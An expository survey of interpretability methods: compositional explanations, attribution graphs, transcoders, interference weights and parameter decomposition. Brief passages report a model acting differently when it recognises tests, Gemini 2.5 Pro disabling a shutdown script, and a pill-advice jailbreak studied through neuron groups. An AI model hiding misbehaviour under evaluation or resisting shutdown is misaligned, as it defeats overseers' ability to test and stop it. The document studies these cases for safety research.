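Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to define what makes an explanation of this kind a good one. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. Their framework separates a network's wiring diagram from the functions inside the boxes of the diagram. An explanation then consists of two mappings. I_S gives each box a description based on its place in the diagram, and I_C gives each function a description based on what it does. The two must commute:

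I_S(box) = I_C(function in the box)

The description given to a box must match the description of the function inside it, which rules out plausible labels that do not fit what the component does. Suppose someone labels the box for C "active only if A and B both are". The label passes if the function is ReLU(A + B − 1), but fails if it is ReLU(A), whose description is "copies A".

Trivial explanations would also pass, since "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a requirement of faithfulness. From the description alone, one must be able to rebuild each function closely enough:

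d(original function, rebuilt function) ≤ ε

d measures the difference between the two functions, and ε is a tolerance that the user sets. The user also chooses the inputs on which to measure d, which matters a great deal for generalisation. ReLU(A + B − 1) and ReLU(A) are identical on the two kinds of message in the training data, so "copies A" is a perfectly faithful description of either function there. The functions differ by 1 on the angry but polite message, so "copies A" is no longer a faithful description of ReLU(A + B − 1) once d covers that message.

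Many explanations may be faithful enough, and among these the framework prefers the least complex. It measures complexity as the length of a description in bits:

total length = wiring + functions in the boxes + cost of relating those functions to human concepts

The first two terms are the representation complexity, which depends only on the network. The last is the interpretation complexity, which depends on the person who wants the explanation.

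A researcher can try to shorten the total by finding a compressive refinement, which redraws the network as simpler parts that together compute the same function. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that identifies animals and their colours. The refined diagram separates these two tasks, which the original diagram combines. With ten animals and ten colours, a table of combinations would need 100 entries, but two separate tables would need 20 in total.

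Simpler parts can be harder for people to understand, however. The paper's parsimony criterion states that a refinement shortens the total, or at least does not lengthen it, exactly when

saving in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

A refinement that saves 80 bits on the first is worthwhile if it adds 30 to the second, but not if it adds 100. This follows directly from the definitions. Gauderis and colleagues also show when every compressive refinement is guaranteed to meet the criterion, but the guarantee requires a code that already gives shorter descriptions to more interpretable networks. They regard the link between compression and human understanding as a conjecture.

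The criterion compares lengths, so it implies nothing about new data. A refinement that computes the same function as the original on all inputs will agree with it on new ones, whatever its length. If the two match only on the training data, preferring the shorter account can do harm. ReLU(A) is shorter than ReLU(A + B − 1), so the shortest account of an AND that matches the training data would be "copies A", which gives the wrong answer for the angry but polite customer. In a short companion piece on computational creativity, Gauderis and colleagues write that faithfulness must hold out of distribution, because creativity depends on going beyond known examples. A researcher would have to test for out-of-distribution faithfulness separately.

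### Can researchers predict without reverse engineering?

Even if the argument is sound, working out the computation may be a laborious way to get predictions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now prefers to pick a concrete task related to safety and try the simplest methods first. It considers near-complete reverse engineering unnecessary for making advanced AI go well, and out of reach for now because of obstacles such as self-repair and the errors of sparse autoencoders.

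Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in activation space that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This gave them a more realistic idea of how the model might behave outside tests, though they knew very little about how it recognised them.

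In another example, researchers correctly predicted a model's behaviour on a new input with very little effort and without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when they told the model that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied.

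The team had also expected classifiers built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to generalise better out of distribution than ordinary ones, because people could understand them, but these classifiers generally did not. This result is evidence against the idea that anything interpretable is automatically more robust. It is less relevant to compositional explanations, because these classifiers detect a concept from active features and do not trace how the model computes those features.

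A footnote in the post points to a more serious difficulty for compositional explanations. The team suspects that networks contain prominent structure that people can understand, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance, and that interpretability has made progress only on the prominent structure. If the heuristics matter most on unusual inputs, a rule that leaves them out will fail on those inputs, where people most need it.

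Leo Gao of OpenAI replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Such a fix can stop working without warning. Someone who understands why a method works is more likely to have one that keeps working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. This might matter in the Claude example, where the DeepMind team acknowledges that the subtracted direction could have contained concepts related to misalignment. Removing it might then have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. The team doubts that this happened, but an account of what the direction does inside the model would be a better reason for confidence.

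Gao also thinks that complete understanding is closer than the DeepMind team suggests. The circuit found in 2022 for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small had more than two dozen attention heads and did not cover the MLPs. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (an attention head in the older circuit has 64 channels). But the group used new networks that it had trained to have few connections, so the comparison is not quite fair. Gao also says that every existing method still scores zero on the field's strictest tests of understanding.

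One commenter objected that it is hard to answer a single question about a model with certainty, because researchers would have to show that no hidden structure in the network invalidates the answer. This is the problem of feature D on the scale of a whole model. The commenter added that if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those of simpler methods, it is unclear why anyone should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another reader asked whether there might be a good explanation for each region of the data but none for all of it. If so, researchers would need to know which region a new input belonged to before using any of these explanations.

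*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability methods have to compete on tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever performs best on the task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

The two camps disagree less about prediction than they appear to in this exchange. The DeepMind team accepts a successful, non-trivial prediction as evidence of understanding, and would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. Tracing a computation would be worth the effort only if it let someone predict something that a few well-chosen prompts would not have revealed. Hidden triggers, such as the test account or the backdoors that Shone and Dunlap audited, are a promising place to look.

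## How can the steps from earlier features to later ones be traced?

In a toy network, a researcher can read a rule such as ReLU(A + B − 1) directly from the weights. In a language model, features affect later ones through MLP blocks, attention heads and normalisation steps, all of which are nonlinear. One way to handle this is to rewrite the model's computation on a single prompt as a set of sums. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this for two Anthropic models and presents the results as attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges show how much each node contributed to later ones.

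### Replacing a layer

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a layer's activations, but tracing how an MLP turns input features into output features still means going through the MLP's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. It is structured like a sparse autoencoder and also uses only a few features at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream.

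Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ then adds up contributions from all features at that layer or before:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} f_k

Here f_k lists the feature activations at layer k, and the columns of D_{k→ℓ} are the decoder vectors that those features write to layer ℓ.

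Models often write the same information at layer after layer, which clutters a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A graph with a cross-layer transcoder merged them into the first layer, and the average path from a token to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter graph may be less faithful. In the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across several layers, and the cross-layer graph does not show this.

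The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only about half of the test cases.

### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

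To get an exact match on a chosen prompt, the team ran the original model and saved three things.

- **Errors.** At each layer and position they recorded y − ŷ, the gap between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and added it back as a constant. If the MLP wrote 3.0 along some direction and the transcoder 2.6, the error term is 0.4.
- **Attention weights.** With these held fixed, a head's output is a plain weighted sum of the vectors it reads.
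- **Normalisation.** Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so they kept that number fixed too.

The only remaining nonlinear step is the one that turns a feature on or off. Every activation and output now equals the original's, but only as long as nobody changes anything. If a researcher alters an early feature, the error term stays at 0.4, even though the real gap would probably change.

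Tracing also stops at error terms, because they have no inputs. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61 per cent of the influence on the answer led back to the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with separate transcoders. The rest started in error terms. Error terms can be a much bigger problem on unusual text. When a user used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors and researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. This makes the method less useful for predicting how a model will behave on unusual inputs.

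Error terms remain large in some newer applications. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in image generators. In the part of the network that processes the image, errors account for 30 per cent of a later feature's input and features for 46 per cent. In the part that processes the text prompt, features account for 84 per cent.

Holding attention fixed has a different drawback, as the Aunt Sally example showed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the direct effects are exact but leave out whatever a feature does by changing the attention pattern.

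Kamath and colleagues traced attention scores back to pairs of features, but they also needed to know which head had carried each piece of information. This is hard when two features are several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a vector can pass through one head or skip them all at each layer, so there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes through five layers, not counting the positions it might visit on the way. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. This meant giving up the transcoder's linear path through the MLPs, and some of the resulting edges may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt being studied.

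They had also tried replacing the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer and dominated the graphs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) continued with this approach in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained thousands of small attention heads that each write along a single direction, with only a few active at once. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses these heads as its attention units.

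### What an edge measures

The edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

edge(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. The matrix J_ℓ maps a vector written at layer ℓ to its effect at the input of t, summed over all routes between them. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged apart from normalisation, and a route through an attention head multiplies it by the saved attention weight and the head's output-value matrix. If each layer has a separate transcoder, the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version.

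Everything to the right of a_s is a single number, the weight from s to t on this prompt. An edge is therefore the activation of s times this weight, and all the edges into a feature, plus any bias, sum to its value before the activation function.

Suppose a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" has two inputs. A "Texas" feature is active at 2.0 with a weight of 0.6, a "capital" feature is active at 1.0 with a weight of 0.5, and the bias is −1.2. Then

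ReLU(0.6 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 1.2) = ReLU(1.2 + 0.5 − 1.2) = 0.5

The edges are 1.2 and 0.5, which makes "Texas" look more than twice as important. Ablation gives a different picture:

| Change to the inputs | Sum before ReLU | Activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Remove "Texas" | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove "capital" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | −1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lower "Texas" by 10% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
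| Lower "capital" by 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Removing either input switches the feature off, so the two form an AND. Their interaction is the drop from removing both minus the drops from removing each alone, or 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. Cutting an input by 10 per cent lowers the feature by 10 per cent of that input's edge, but removing the input lowers it by less than the full edge because the feature can't fall below zero.

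Someone who knows the edges and the bias can work out every row of the table. The ablation results alone are not enough to do this. Two edges of 0.6 with a bias of −0.7 would give the same three drops of 0.5, but a 10 per cent cut in "Texas" would then cause a drop of 0.06 instead of 0.12.

Attribution patching, which assumes a constant slope, makes the same mistake about removal. It predicts that removing "Texas" will reduce the later feature's activation by 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2, which is more than its entire activation. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope over the whole range from zero to the current activation. For "Texas", the slope is zero up to an activation of about 1.17 and 0.6 from there to 2.0. The average is 0.25, which gives the correct drop of 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a few points, each of which needs its own backward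 pass, and the estimates are noisy in deep models.

A graph normally shows only active features, so without "Texas" the "Austin" feature would be missing from it. Inactive features can be very important to an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model makes up an answer, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two. This method works if the researcher already has a good idea of what to compare.

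### Pruning the graph and testing it

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" gets 1.2/1.7, or 71 per cent, and "capital" gets 29 per cent. If A is the matrix of all these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

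B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The A² term covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths, and so on. By default the team keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then removes minor edges between them. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Ranking contributions by size works well when they add up, but when a feature needs two inputs together, it can keep one and drop the other. If "Texas" and "capital" were the only two candidates, the 80 per cent rule would keep "Texas" and drop "capital", and a reader of the pruned graph would expect the "Austin" feature to fire for Texas alone.

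A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so the team groups nodes that do the same job on the prompt into supernodes. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters here, so the team puts them in one supernode.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing features in the original model. They altered a feature's contribution over a range of layers, held attention fixed, along with the MLP outputs in that range, and let the later layers respond. A direct edge is almost certain to pass this test, because the same weights produce both the edge and the measured effect. Longer chains are more informative. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A should also weaken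 C. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature.

One of the best examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both answers stayed close to 95, which supports the separation into paths, but the last digit matched the prediction only in the first case.

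Most of the tests were looser than this. To change an answer, the team often had to push features to the negative of their normal value or beyond, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the two had moved in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly with depth. Attribution graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about which features drive which, but they predict poorly how large an effect will be many layers later.

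### Tracing with the model's own neurons

A transcoder also has to be trained for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Arora and colleagues avoided this training by tracing with the model's own neurons, which also removes the transcoder's error terms.

They run the model normally and change only the backward pass, which calculates slopes. In that pass, they treat attention weights and normalisation as constants. They also hold constant the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function, SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), by fixing σ(g), which lies between 0 and 1, at its value on the prompt. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the resulting slope.

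Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two numbers. For 3 × 2 = 6, activation times slope credits each factor with the full 6, a total of 12. The method, which goes by the name RelP, halves the slopes at every such product, so that each factor gets 3 and the total comes out right. (Removing either factor would still cost all 6, so the difference between attribution and ablation remains.)

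The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". The team kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained on sentences not used to select the neurons. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they counted the coordinates of the MLP block's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, which makes circuits about 100 times larger.

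The selected connections preserved the behaviour less well than the selected neurons did. Keeping about a tenth of the possible connections among the top 1,000 neurons preserved just over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders clearly beat neurons on graph quality and on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison only used neurons above an activation threshold, and that nobody had tried the same tracing with ordinary neurons. The two results don't really conflict, because a circuit of 200 neurons can be harder to read than a circuit of 200 features.

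The team tested whether neuron circuits are readable by tracing how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same groups with transcoder features in a different model. Multiplying the activations in a group by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes made sense. For instance, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

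The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose the multiplier separately for each group, and these choices explain some of the neatness of the results. A test of one neuron in the "say a capital" group is more convincing because it covered 50 questions about different states. Adjusting that neuron alone made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of them.

### A test on a known mechanism

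Matching a mechanism already found by another method is stronger evidence that circuit tracing works than matching an earlier graph. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that this ability depends largely on certain MLP neurons, which lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones. If circuit tracing works, it should find features that do the same, and the boundary between lowered and raised scores should move when the starting year changes.

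In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features that contributed most to the top ten answers, and measured how each one affected every possible end year for about 100 starting years.

The method found many relevant features with little manual work, but few had a boundary that moved with the starting year. The strongest input to "18" raised years above 12 or so, especially above 60, whatever the starting year. For a war that began in 1790, it would still promote 1762. Another feature was active only for starting years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the reverse of the task. Others promoted even numbers, multiples of 5 or numbers ending in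 2, and had no obvious counterpart in the original study. The even-number feature was also active in the middle of phrases like "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposites in general.

A model that compares numbers should work for any starting year, whereas one that looks up each year separately could fail on a year that was rare in its training data. The known mechanism suggests that the model compares numbers, but the narrow features look more like a lookup table, so a reader who had only the graph might predict the wrong failures. The features may be narrow because of the transcoder, which can split one general operation into many special cases, or because of how they were chosen. The original study averaged over many prompts, while Goodfire selected features using just one and suggests that more prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

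### From one graph to many

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, address this restriction by combining neuron graphs from a whole set of prompts. For each neuron on each prompt, their system records how much every input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

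Two neurons with a similarity of 0.9 for inputs but 0.1 for outputs get a combined score of only 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Negative similarities count as zero, which keeps neurons with the same triggers but opposite effects in separate groups. Language models then describe each group, and other models score each description by trying to predict the group's inputs and effects from it.

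The system found sensible groups for the question about Dallas with almost no human help. Turning off the group it labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent.

The team also studied a jailbreak in which an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful advice 28 per cent of the time. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised this to 90 per cent, and switching the group off lowered it to 12 per cent. Across about 150 rewordings of the prompt, the group's attribution had a correlation of 0.71 with how often the jailbreak worked, so it accounts for about half of the variation. These were the same rewordings that the system had used to form the groups, so we don't know how well it would predict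 new ones. (Whether circuits carry over to other inputs is a question for later sections.)

Automation also saves labour. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. They gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to sort them into groups, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". They also annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a model pick the ten most interesting, and judged two of these worth reporting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were already active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead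 River".

The sorting relied on what each feature responds to and ignored the edges between features. For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 followed in the examples they read, but it responded to "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They noticed only because they could plot the feature's activation for every pair of two-digit numbers. There is no such complete table for features related to refusal or harm, so a wrong label there would be much harder to spot.

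## Can the computation be read from the weights, for every input at once?

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt, and building one for a new prompt requires running the model on that prompt. To predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried, a researcher needs a description that holds for every input. The weights are the obvious place to look for one because they don't change with the input.

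### Virtual weights

Two components in different layers of a transformer usually connect only through the residual stream, with no weight directly between them. The earlier component's direct effect on the later one is their virtual weight, the dot product of what the earlier one writes and what the later one reads.

Suppose the stream has three numbers, a feature for French text writes (2, 1, 0), and a later neuron reads with the weights (0.5, 1, −3). Then

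virtual weight = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 2

If we ignore layer normalisation, each unit of the feature's activation raises the neuron's input by 2 on any text. For a route through an attention head, the virtual weight also includes the head's output-value matrix and gives the effect per unit of attention.

With a virtual weight for every pair of components, a researcher could in principle read a network as a table of connections. The table's size is a problem, since the 30 million transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. Another problem is that many entries may not mean anything.

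### Interference weights

Suppose a stream has only two numbers but has to carry three features, for French text, legal text and recipes. Each feature has a matching neuron further on that promotes suitable words. French writes (1, 0), legal writes (0, 1) and recipe writes (0.6, 0.8), and each neuron reads along the direction of its own feature. The virtual weights are:

| Feature | French neuron | Legal neuron | Recipe neuron |
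|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Legal | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Recipe | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The 0.8 in this table between recipes and legal language exists only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. A reader could mistake it for a sign that the model associates the two. Anthropic's researchers call such connections interference weights. They arise when features share too few dimensions, and they either don't affect the model's performance on its data or make it worse.

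A network can tolerate some interference. If only one feature is active at a time, and every neuron in the example subtracts 0.8 from its input before applying a ReLU, the neuron for the active feature outputs 0.2 and the other two output zero.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks in which they could tell real connections from interference. In their more realistic version, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. They suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to analysing whole models. Researchers used attribution graphs to study one prompt at a time in large part to avoid it.

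### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no layer normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of its matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total.

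One of them is a clear case of interference. The model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", adding "E" after the token "IN". But on the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The model still gets the word right because the other paths give "utions" low scores.

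To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p the probability of the token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 500 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its token is never plausible when the source is active.

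Helpfulness measures whether the change improves the predictions:

helpfulness = average loss without the weight − average loss with it

A positive value means the model does worse without the weight. This score tests for interference more directly, but it takes a lot of compute because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and lifted "E" to second place. Position in the text has little net effect on a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, because position reaches the feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and their effects almost cancel. The feature's largest positive weights came from positions, which wrongly suggested that it tracks position, and looking at either route alone would have been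 misleading.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent of the 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped on average. About 2.4 per cent of the weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but that is still 8 million connections for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better scoring method would not help much, and that researchers need a better set of units to connect.

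### Weights that do nothing on known text

Both scores are averages over text from the training data. Someone who wants to predict behaviour on unusual text can't safely discard a weight because it scored badly, as the French, legal and recipe features show. If the training data never contain French legal documents, removing the 0.6 and 0.8 from the table changes nothing, because they never push a neuron above its threshold. Now give the network a French contract. The stream holds (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the neurons respond as follows:

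| Neuron | All weights kept | Interference removed |
|---|---|---|
| French | ReLU(1 − 0.8) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Legal | ReLU(1 − 0.8) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recipe | ReLU(0.6 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.6 | 0 |

The contract activates the recipe neuron three times as strongly as a real recipe does. Anyone with the full table could have calculated this in advance, but a full table for a real model is too long to read. The cleaned table is shorter but gives the wrong prediction.

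A weight that is only a side effect of limited space can also look just like one that implements a rare but real rule. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. The connection from the dormant feature D to the model's apologies would also go unused on ordinary messages.

Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think it quite likely, though they are not fully convinced, that researchers can ignore interference when studying whether a model is aligned, because it doesn't reflect anything that training favoured. That assumption may be reasonable for studying what a model has learned to do, but it is a poor one for predicting what the model will do with a strange input.

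### Splitting the weights into parts

If tokens, neurons and features are the wrong units, researchers could look for units in the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler sets of weights, each of which ideally implements one mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, with three aims:

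- **Faithful.** The parts add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimal.** For any one input, as few parts as possible are enough to reproduce the output.
- **Simple.** Each part involves as few directions and layers as possible.

A part can span many neurons and several layers. If a network's knowledge that the sky is blue is stored in scattered places, one part could hold all of it, and removing that part should not change the network's output on inputs where it doesn't use that knowledge.

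A small matrix shows how the aims work together. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and suppose its inputs are always (1, 0) or (1, 1). Here are two ways to split it into two parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another:

| Split | First part | Second part | Parts active on (1, 0) | Parts active on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By rows | reads (1, 1), writes (1, 0) | reads (0, 2), writes (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
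| By use | reads (1, −1), writes (1, 0) | reads (0, 2), writes (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both splits add up to the same matrix and are equally simple, but the second needs only one part for each input, so the method should prefer it.

Braun and colleagues find the parts by training. They run the network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. They then run it again with only the top contributors and adjust those parts to bring the output closer to the original. Two penalties keep the sum of the parts close to the real weights and each part simple. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons and one whose functions extended across layers.

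### Decomposing a language model

The first version needed too much compute for larger networks and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the earlier estimates of each component's contribution with random partial removals of components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, working mainly at Goodfire, added removals chosen adversarially to do as much damage as possible. They applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

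VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each with one vector V that it reads along and one vector U that it writes. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. During training, the method replaces the matrix with

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ

where each m_c can be anything from g_c to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should hardly change for any permitted combination. Since nobody can try them all, the method tests random combinations and searches for especially harmful ones. It also penalises high importance, so that it marks as few subcomponents as possible.

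VPD's rule must hold for any combination of subcomponents, which matters for generalisation. A decomposition could have one part for each training text, built to give the right output on that text alone. It would match the model perfectly on the training data, but it would be a lookup table and wouldn't apply to new text. VPD's rule excludes it because switching on the parts for other texts would spoil the output. If the rule holds, a researcher can also combine the subcomponents that explain one text with those that explain another to get an account that works for both.

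Bushnaq and colleagues give prediction as one reason for working with parameters. A transcoder's functions differ in form from the network's own, which they say makes it hard to predict how the model's algorithm will perform outside the distribution it was studied on. Their subcomponents, by contrast, always form a valid set of weights for the original architecture.

The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 of them matter at each token. It also covers attention, where a single subcomponent often spans several heads. With only the subcomponents that matter, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 12 per cent of its training.

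Bushnaq and colleagues also searched, without the adversary, for the smallest set of subcomponents that kept the model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost". They found six, which raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. One path carried femaleness forward from "princess", and another connected "lost" with pronouns. The same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost", so by the usual standards this was an excellent circuit. But when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six promoted "her" without suppressing the paths to other answers. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and with those the probability was 0.443 in the worst case.

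Even the full decomposition fails under a stronger attack. A 320-step adversarial search found supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changed the output drastically. The team doesn't know how much robustness is enough, since a perfect adversary could also exploit meaningless interference.

The subcomponents' labels may also be misleading for novel inputs. The decomposition accounts for all the weights in the matrices it covers, so it would include a connection from feature D. But if D is never active in the data used to train the decomposition, those data don't determine which subcomponent the connection ends up in. It could end up in one whose label has nothing to do with test accounts, or in the small remainder that the method sets aside. A reader of the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a related worry, that circuits rare in pretraining text might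 become active much more often after later training.

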